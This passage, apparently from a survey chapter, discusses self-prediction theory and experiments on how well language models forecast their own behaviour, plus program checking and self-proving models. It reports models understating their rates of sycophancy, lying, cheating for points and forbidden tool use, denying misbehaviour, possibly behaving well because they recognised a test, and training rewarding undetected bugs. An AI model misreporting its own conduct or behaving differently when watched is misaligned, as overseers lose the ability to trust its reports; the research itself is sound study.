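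The conditions for a fixed point may also fail in more realistic models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a whole economy with uncertainty. Even in economies that are otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

But publication sometimes makes forecasting easier. Palacio-Vera's model includes people who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is like this and fully believes the forecast, the forecaster can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible, because publishing the forecast causes the result it predicts.

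For a single decision, the forecaster can publish a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose an agent sees a forecast that it will delete a file with probability q, and then deletes it with probability 1 − q. A forecast of q = 1/2 is correct, though no more informative than a coin toss. Scriven overlooked this possibility in arguing that a chooser can falsify forecasts of frequencies just as easily. If the predictor expects the chooser to take an option r% of the time, Scriven suggests taking it (100 − r)% of the time instead, but this makes the forecast correct when r = 50. A chooser can falsify every forecast only if its probability of acting jumps as the forecast changes. For example, no value of q is correct if the agent deletes the file whenever q is below 1/2 and keeps it otherwise.

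Self-consistent forecasts also appear in game theory. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, by Kakade and Foster, describes players who repeatedly choose their best actions in response to a public forecast of the game. The forecasts satisfy a weak form of calibration and are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who expect an equilibrium have no reason to depart from it, so a forecast of one can remain accurate after it is published.

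### Retraining until the forecast settles

A forecaster who doesn't know R can still publish a forecast, observe the result, train a new predictor on it, and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, analyses this procedure. A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

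Suppose a developer forecasts that P% of an agent's tasks will fail, and engineers add more checks when the forecast is higher. If the failure rate is then (30 − 0.5P)%, the stable forecast, meaning the one that comes true, is 20%. A developer who starts at 30% and keeps retraining will get 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%. If the engineers react more strongly and the failure rate is (50 − 1.5P)%, or zero when that would be negative, the stable forecast is still 20%, but retraining moves away from it. Starting at 22%, the forecasts go to 17%, 24.5% and 13.25%, and eventually alternate between 0% and 50%.

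The convergence theorem uses three constants:

- ε measures how sensitive the data are to the predictor. If the predictor's parameters change by a distance d, the distribution of the data shifts by at most εd.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is a minimum for how strongly the error function curves upwards as the parameters change, which ensures that it has a single lowest point.

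Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the example, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. The calmer engineers give ε = 0.5 and the others give ε = 1.5. A chooser whose behaviour flips at a threshold has no finite ε, because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the result.

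Perdomo and colleagues caution that a stable predictor isn't always the most accurate one. A forecast that is slightly wrong on average could have a lower total error if it causes results to vary much less. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates are small enough.

Older data can help when retraining on the latest results fails. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) combine data from several rounds and prove convergence for a broader class of problems. In the example with the stronger reaction, averaging the results of the last two rounds is enough. Starting from 22%, the forecasts then go to 17%, 20.75%, 21.7%, 18.2% and 20.1%, and gradually settle at 20%.

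### Reflective oracles

Even a flip at a threshold has a consistent solution if the forecast may be random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use this idea in *Reflective Oracles* to model agents that reason about other agents like themselves. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that returns the answer to a question in one step. Here, a program can ask the oracle whether some program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If M always finishes and outputs either 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys these rules:

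- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle always returns "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle always returns "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

Suppose a contrarian program queries an oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always return "yes", and the program would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always return "no", and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, with the oracle returning each answer half the time. An observer who separately asked the oracle the same question would get an answer that matched the program's output only half the time, as in the bound of 1 − δ/2.

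Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to prove that some oracle obeys these rules for all programs at once. It is never wrong about whether a probability is above or below p, even for programs that consult it. They also show that agents play a Nash equilibrium if they use the oracle to predict one another and each choose the best response.

No program can serve as the oracle, because a contrarian could calculate which answer that program was more likely to return and do the opposite. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that a program can approach a reflective oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle. However, there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. For a finite number of questions about time-limited programs, a computer can find consistent answers, but the search may be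 extremely slow.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer could in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs do and about the method's own probabilities. The method revises these probabilities every day as a theorem prover confirms more statements.

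The method treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It counts as a logical inductor if no trading program that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount of money. To achieve this, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues repeats two steps each day:

1. It combines the trades of a growing list of trading programs, each with a limited budget.
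2. It searches for prices at which these combined trades could gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, because the algorithm allows only trades that vary continuously with the price. A trading program can't buy 100 tickets at every price below 50 cents and sell 100 at every price above it, but has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises.

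This also lets the method handle diagonal cases. For example, each day could bring a new statement that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trading program could profit by buying tickets if the price were well below 50 cents, since the statement would be true, and by selling them if the price were well above 50 cents, since it would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of these statements approaches 50 cents over time. The same reasoning works for any threshold. The inductor can't predict whether such a statement is true, but the paradox doesn't prevent it from learning about other statements.

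The inductor also learns about halting without solving the halting problem. Suppose an efficient procedure lists programs that all halt. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the nth program halting. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, even if the programs run for far longer than it would take to calculate the probabilities. If none of the listed programs ever halts, the inductor learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit, even when nobody can prove that they run forever. It also learns to estimate its own current probabilities with ever smaller errors.

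All these guarantees hold only in the limit. The theorems don't give a day by which the probabilities will be within, say, one percentage point of where they should be, and the early probabilities may be very bad. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, because it has to track a growing list of trading programs and try one set of prices after another until it finds a suitable one.

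## Experiments on how well language models predict themselves

Language models come without even the long-run guarantees of a logical inductor, so researchers have to measure how well they predict themselves.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has self-knowledge. In Gondil's refusal experiment, anyone who knows that AI assistants refuse plainly harmful requests and answer plainly safe ones could also have predicted many of the responses. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. To test for it, they need a second predictor that has seen the same data and a simple baseline, such as always guessing the model's most common response.

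### Training models on their own behaviour

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. One of its tasks, Predict Tokens, concerns the model's own output. *Looking Inward*, published later that year, added an outside predictor. The study asked the model to forecast a property of its response, such as the second character, because a model could reproduce the response itself by answering the prompt. The model had to forecast without written reasoning, and the study then compared the forecast with the model's actual response in a separate conversation.

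Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on six datasets that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For the outside predictor, they trained a different model on the same records:

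| Model whose responses are predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model did better when predicting itself, so the gap can't be due to one of them being a better predictor in general. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But for the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

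The self-trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their responses were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" 70% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model would give "a" a probability of 70%. On such a task, the average deviation of Llama's forecasts from perfect calibration fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, while training an outside predictor reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, so they gave no direct information about the probabilities of other answers.

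In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this also changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other prompts. GPT-4o had no new training in predicting itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised record of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

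The researchers suggest that a model may simulate itself. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the "u". They didn't test this directly, but it would explain why the method failed for responses too long to simulate in one pass through the network. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

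The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy, defined here as changing an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own answer changes with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted them with 76.5% accuracy after training on the same records. The training also did not consistently improve models' performance on the rest of the Situational Awareness Dataset, except on Predict Tokens.

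### Forecasts without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them to predict their own behaviour. In one benchmark task, a model had to name the k-th word of the response it would give to a prompt, for k from 1 to 10. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

In another task, models forecast the result of their own reasoning about ethical dilemmas with two options. The researchers let a model reason about each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to forecast, without reasoning, the choice it would make after reasoning. As a baseline, they also asked it to resolve the dilemma immediately. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecasts matched the choices it made after reasoning much more closely than the immediate answers did. The model could therefore anticipate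 part of the effect of reasoning before doing any.

This needn't be self-knowledge, though. Naphade and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-32B for a forecast made it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. Transferring this attention pattern to the gut answer at one layer produced 23.9% of the difference between the gut answer and the forecast. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking the model to consider the dilemma carefully might work as well as asking for a forecast.

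Across the benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This comparison is a weaker control than the one in *Looking Inward*, because Naphade and colleagues didn't train the other models on the target's behaviour. If every model made its forecasts by working out what it would do itself, each would predict itself best, but an observer with enough examples of its behaviour might do equally well.

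A smaller experiment shows how ordinary training could produce some self-prediction. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. Afterwards it was better at answering questions about what its first or second word would be, although it had never seen such questions in training.

### Stricter controls

Song and colleagues, however, found no privileged access in 2025 when they asked models about their own understanding of language, according to Geiping's *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026). In another paper that year, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could copy the model and run the copy, so a forecast that takes as much computation as running the model would have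 to be more reliable than the run itself.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their internal states. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations while it read them. After seeing labelled examples, the model could often assign new sentences to the right group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the model had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

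They found the same problem when they tested how models resolve conflicts between a learned fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and contrary evidence in the prompt. Llama 3 70B was 46% accurate at predicting how strongly it would hold to the learned fact. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

Jack Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic in 2025 avoided this problem by changing the model's activations directly. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, asked Claude models whether they detected an injected "thought", and found that they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the researchers offered "prompt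 manipulation" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. Even a model that can notice a disturbance may not be able to predict its own behaviour.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for strong introspection, which would require a model to represent its own internal states as such. They accept that the models in *Looking Inward* may have privileged access, but say that simulating a response would be enough to explain it. This objection matters less for self-prediction, because an accurate forecast is just as useful if it comes from simulation.

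### When self-reports match behaviour

The experiments so far mostly concern single responses. To forecast a tendency, researchers often give models questionnaires designed for people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. One was the Big Five questionnaire, which measures broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other was based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts a specific action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. This second questionnaire includes, for example, a question about whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

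They tested 11 models on risk-taking in that game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Each model answered the questionnaire and did the task under 54 combinations of settings, and the researchers correlated its answers with its behaviour. When both took place in one conversation, answers to the specific questionnaire had an average correlation of +0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. Scores on the Big Five predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour.

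Separating the two conversations changed the results:

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped responses under the settings where they reported the strongest intention to avoid bias.

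For sycophancy, the researchers found that reading and answering the questionnaire had changed how the models behaved afterwards. The models' answers were fairly consistent between the two kinds of session (a correlation of +0.59), but their behaviour wasn't (−0.02). The high correlation between answers and behaviour in a shared conversation therefore arose partly because answering the questions led the models to act as they had predicted. This is a good reason to collect forecasts in a separate conversation, as Gondil did.

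Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models personas, such as a named character with an occupation. This made the models' self-reports more varied and more consistent between sessions, but it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour arises because questionnaires written for people cover the wrong traits. It used 300 new items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested detail. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The gap remained, except for verbosity.

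### Nine behavioural tests

Blandfort and Pawar compared self-reports with a much wider range of outside predictors. Their twelve entries were six smaller models and three leading models that each appeared twice, once with reasoning and once without. The nine tests covered knowledge, sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents.

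Each test measured a rate under several conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after a user insisted on another, in each of several school or university subjects. A predictor estimated the rate for each subject, and its score was the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. A high score therefore required identifying the subjects in which the model gave in more often.

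Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain random error. If a model gives in on 30% of physics questions in the long run, a sample of 20 questions could easily show 20% or 40%. The reliability of the measurements, R, is the share of the variation between conditions that reflects real differences rather than sampling error. A predictor that knew every long-run rate would have an expected correlation of about √R, called the noise ceiling. If R is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.4 is half the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated R by simulating repeated measurements, and excluded any combination of model and test for which R was below 0.5.

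The table gives the average correlation for each method, and the median share of the noise ceiling that it reached.

| Information and question | Correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation: what would you do? | +0.04 | 0% |
| Description: what would AI agents in general do? | +0.16 | 16% |
| Two descriptions: in which are you more likely to do it? | +0.22 | 29% |
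| The model's measured rates under other conditions: what would you do? | +0.19 | 23% |
| The same rates, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 | 34% |
| The exact test questions: what would you do? | +0.24 | 27% |
| The exact questions: what would AI agents in general do? | +0.28 | 36% |
| The exact questions: average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | 47% |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | 69% |

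More information helped, but asking about the model itself didn't measurably help, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, and found an average correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of the others. The models seem to answer questions about themselves by applying a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave.

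The figure of +0.53 isn't a fair target for self-prediction, because it uses measurements of other models on the same conditions. Its purpose is to show how much of the behaviour is common to all models. If the other models' average has a correlation r with a model's rates, and the noise ceiling is c, the share of real variation specific to that model is

1 − (r/c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, this is about 44%. The share was about 4% for the knowledge test, because models find the same subjects difficult, so there was almost nothing for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others. It was about 97% for a test in which a customer presses an airline's AI agent to break company policy. The other models' average was useless for predicting results on that test, at −0.09, but models shown the test material still reached only +0.11. But the test had only seven conditions, and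 the models saw only how each conversation began, so the result is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the percentage suggests.

After allowing for the behaviour that all models share, answers based on the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with what remained. This is a small sign of something more specific, but a model might achieve it by reading the questions carefully, without knowing anything about itself.

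The leading models were not detectably better at self-report than the smaller ones. The estimated difference was +0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the leading models could still be modestly better.

The correlations also leave out some correct forecasts. In a test of misuse under pressure, every model said it would not use a forbidden tool under any condition. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 in both settings were right, as they never used one. The analysis had to exclude these cases because a correlation can't be calculated when behaviour doesn't vary. The low averages therefore measure how well models predict differences in their behaviour, and omit these correct forecasts of "never". These models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

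### The flattering bias

Given only a description of the situation, models underestimated their rates by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 42 points in the test of misuse under pressure. To find out how much of this came from asking about the model itself, Blandfort and Pawar compared the personal question with the general one. The personal question lowered the estimates by an average of 15 points on the six tests in which a high rate is harmful, but raised them by 7 points on the knowledge test, where a high rate reflects well on the model.

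More precise questions could make the denial worse. One Gemini model gave an average estimate of 75% when asked in general terms how often it would exploit a scoring system. Its estimate fell to zero when the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points.

Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the bias but doesn't make the answers more accurate overall. Given only a description, models were off by an average of 25 points on the personal question and 27 on the general one. In the test of cheating for points, answers to the personal question were 2 points too low on average, while answers to the general one were 31 points too high. Errors in the general answers cancel out more, which helps when estimating an average over many tests but not when estimating one particular rate.

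### Why fine-tuning moved the target

If models lack self-knowledge, training might supply it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often the models agreed with statements in a large set of questionnaires, then tested them on question categories they hadn't seen. The models had to predict how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when this means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". Models differ a lot in this respect, so general knowledge of how AI assistants behave is of little use for predicting it.

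Training made every model better at predicting itself, but it also changed how the models answered. After training, the forecasts of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to describe how it behaved before training. Google's Gemma 4 31B changed less than half as much, and its forecasts correlated equally well with both, at about 0.95. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, as in the retraining procedure for performative prediction, but the experiment covered only one round.

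The change can also make training look more effective than it is. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, even though those models had not been trained to predict Llama. It rose because fine-tuning had made Llama's behaviour more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 of the improvement could be a gain in self-knowledge.

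The gains were also narrow. When the researchers repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its self-reports about rates barely changed, with an average correlation of +0.18 before training and +0.19 after. This helps reconcile the two studies, since a model can learn to predict individual responses without learning how often it does something.

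Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. A model's response to a single prompt depends on activations that it calculates when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect the forecast to information that is already there. A rate over many situations isn't present in the activations for any one of them, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact. Researchers could test this hypothesis by looking for such rates in a model's activations.

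Because a model changes during training, data about its own processing can go out of date unless it is updated. Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing, such as which of several specialised subnetworks was most active for a given word, and took the correct answers from the current version of the model at each stage. Using answers from an earlier version would reward the model for inferring them from the text instead of from its present state. Geiping reports that models learned to report these facts without losing other abilities. This does not settle whether the training also helps them forecast their behaviour.

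### What caused the errors

Blandfort and Pawar divide a self-prediction into steps at which information can be lost. The researcher words a question, and the model interprets it, draws on what it knows about itself and reports an answer. Separately, the model's tendencies produce behaviour, which the test measures. The prediction can also be wrong because asking the question or training the model changes the behaviour.

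Models shown the exact test questions reached only about a quarter of the noise ceilings, which already allow for the measurement error that limits every score. The wording of the questions explains some of the shortfall, since models did better with the exact questions than with only a description. Merely explaining how the test worked didn't help.

Models might also have information about their own behaviour that they don't report. Asking them to choose between two situations recovered some information that they denied when asked for a rate. But another method, which let a model report how many behaviours on a list it would engage in without saying which, produced no useful predictions. In the misuse test, slang wording stopped Llama 4 Maverick's denials, and the model's correlation reached +0.47, but the same wording didn't work on the other models. Denial of bad behaviour therefore accounts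 for only part of the problem.

The models in *Looking Inward* most likely failed to predict their long responses because they had too little computation available. A model that has to predict the main character of a story without writing anything can do far less computation than it would use to write the story. The experiment imposed this limit, so no hierarchy theorem is needed to explain the failures. Without the limit, a copy of the model could write the story first and then read off the name.

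Computation seems to matter less in the nine behavioural tests. Letting the leading models reason before they forecast raised the correlation by 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.06 for GPT-5.5, but lowered it by 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 5. Their forecasts about AI agents in general changed in the same direction, and those from DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 improved more than their forecasts about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also ran each model on scenarios that another model had invented from the description of the test. This method used the most computation, but its correlation was only +0.14. It reached +0.56 on one test, of blackmail and similar misconduct by agents. On the others, the invented scenarios probably differed too much from the real ones, which more computing power wouldn't fix.

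A poor self-model is the best explanation for most of the remaining error in these tests. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models better than they predicted themselves from the same records. When an outsider does better with the same information, the behaviour must be at least that predictable, and no theorem about prediction can explain the difference.

None of these studies shows that a diagonal input caused an error. In *Looking Inward* and in Blandfort and Pawar's study, the model couldn't react to the forecast, because the forecast wasn't in the conversation where the behaviour was measured. Fine-tuning changed the behaviour, but nothing suggests that the change was specifically away from the forecasts.

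The result that looks most like a model acting against its own forecast comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues. When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the model's behaviour tended to go against its self-reports, with an overall correlation of −0.53. A negative correlation could arise because the model read its self-reports and did the opposite, or because the self-reports were wrong and had no effect on its behaviour. Researchers could distinguish the two by inserting a randomly chosen forecast into the conversation before the task. If the model then tended to do the opposite of whichever forecast it saw, the forecast would be causing the error.

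## How well a system can check its own answers

A model that can't predict its answer to a question may still be able to check the answer once it has one, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a program has to split 8,051 into two smaller factors and outputs 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking whether programs factor all numbers correctly, but someone who needs the factors of 8,051 only has to check this one output.

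### Program checking

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed this idea into a theory. Their checker takes a program P and an input x. It can toss coins and run P on x and on other inputs, but it doesn't use P's code. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts P's answer for x.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker almost certainly rejects it.

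If a program P is right about an input x but wrong about some other input, the checker may either accept P's answer for x or report a bug. The definition of a checker assumes that P always finishes. The checker must also be simpler than the known programs for the problem, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself and might make the same mistakes.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose P reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker repeats these steps:

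1. Toss a coin to choose G or H, and shuffle the labels of a copy of the chosen graph.
2. Run P to find out whether the shuffled copy is isomorphic to G.
3. Reject if P returns "no" for a copy of G or "yes" for a copy of H.

If P is right on every input, it passes every round. But if G and H are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so P has a 50% chance of passing each round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. If P instead reports that the graphs are isomorphic, the checker runs P on related graphs to find a relabelling that turns G into H, then checks that relabelling directly.

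The checker uses P's answers to related questions to detect a false answer, without having its own method for solving the problem. This works better for some problems than for others. For 3-SAT, it is easy to check an assignment that satisfies all the conditions, but nobody knows an equally easy way to check a claim that no such assignment exists.

### Self-testing and self-correcting programs

Sometimes a program's other answers can also be used to correct a mistake. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to do this for many numerical problems. The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

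Let f(x) = 3x, using the numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the last two digits of any result. Suppose a program P computes this function correctly except that it returns 21 instead of 20 for the input 40. P errs on 1% of inputs, and running it on 40 again only repeats the error. We can correct the error by choosing a random number r and calculating P(40 + r) − P(r). If r is 17, this gives 71 − 51 = 20, which is right.

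Taken separately, r and 40 + r are each equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so P has a 1% chance of erring on each. The result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time. In this example, it is wrong only when r is 0 or 40. If we try three independent values of r and take the majority result, at least two of the tries must fail for us not to get the right answer. The probability of this is at most

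3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. With five tries, it falls below 0.01%. These limits apply to every input, including 40. The method turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very probably right on any given input.

We also need evidence that P errs rarely. A self-tester can choose random x and y and check whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). In the example, this check fails for about 3% of pairs. Rubinfeld and colleagues proved that a program that seldom fails this test agrees with some linear function on most inputs. That function could be the wrong one, since a program for 5x would also pass. The tester therefore also checks that P(r + 1) − P(r) = 3 for random values of r. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that we can make both the tester and the corrector as reliable as we like, short of certainty.

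The correction, like Lipton's method for the permanent, requires random self-reducibility. Multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication also have this property. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) extended the approach to polynomials in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*.

Most questions people ask language models have no such structure. We could ask a model the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer, but the rewordings aren't random questions and the errors aren't independent. If the model has learned a false date for a battle, it may repeat that date every time. Agreement between answers can still be useful evidence, as it was in the termination experiments, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that random self-reducibility does.

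### Models that prove their answers

Another approach is to train a model to supply a proof with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call this a Self-Proving model. The model gives an answer y to an input x, then responds to questions from a verifier, a fast program that people have written for that type of problem. The verifier finally accepts or rejects the answer. The guarantees are as follows:

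- **Completeness:** some prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to every input.
- **Soundness:** for every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever model it is dealing with.
- **Verifiability:** for inputs drawn from a particular distribution, the trained model gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β.

The first two are worst-case guarantees about the verifier, and soundness holds even against a model with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. The third is a typical-case measure of the model. It implies that the model's answers are right with probability at least β − s on inputs from the same distribution. If users send different kinds of input, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the limit on the verifier's chance of accepting a false one doesn't change.

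Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 4 and −5, for which

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so s is zero.

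They trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for valid proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

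The best of the models that gave proofs was wrong 1.4% of the time, and the verifier rejects all of those answers. It also rejects the 2.6% of answers that were right but lacked a valid proof. A user who relies only on proved answers therefore gets an abstaining predictor, which answers 96% of the time and is never wrong. The gap between correct answers and valid proofs was much larger for termination.

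This demonstration uses an easy problem, since a short program can calculate greatest common divisors without a language model. Each new type of problem also needs its own verifier and, with the current training methods, a separate model. In theory, the approach could work for every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, because all such problems have interactive proofs. But finding the proof may take enormous computation, and someone has to define the right answer precisely, which is difficult for a question such as whether an essay is persuasive.

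For some large classes of computation, a verifier can check a claim about the result with much less work than repeating the computation. But the system making the claim still has to do the computation, so this doesn't give it a faster way to forecast its own behaviour.

### Later work on verification

A later version appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). Amit and colleagues report that their second training method, which rewards a model when the verifier accepts, has since become widely used in a form called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. However, an automatic reward isn't necessarily sound. If software tests miss a bug, training will reward a program that contains it.

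Other researchers have replaced the hand-written verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the verifier is a trained model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person in that role, and notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly. The worst-case guarantee depends on that assumption, which people and trained models don't always meet.

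A model can also learn to judge its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to do this could solve problems about as well as models trained to produce solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so with about 25% as many tokens. Checking and solving therefore seem to draw on similar skills in these models, so a model may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it.

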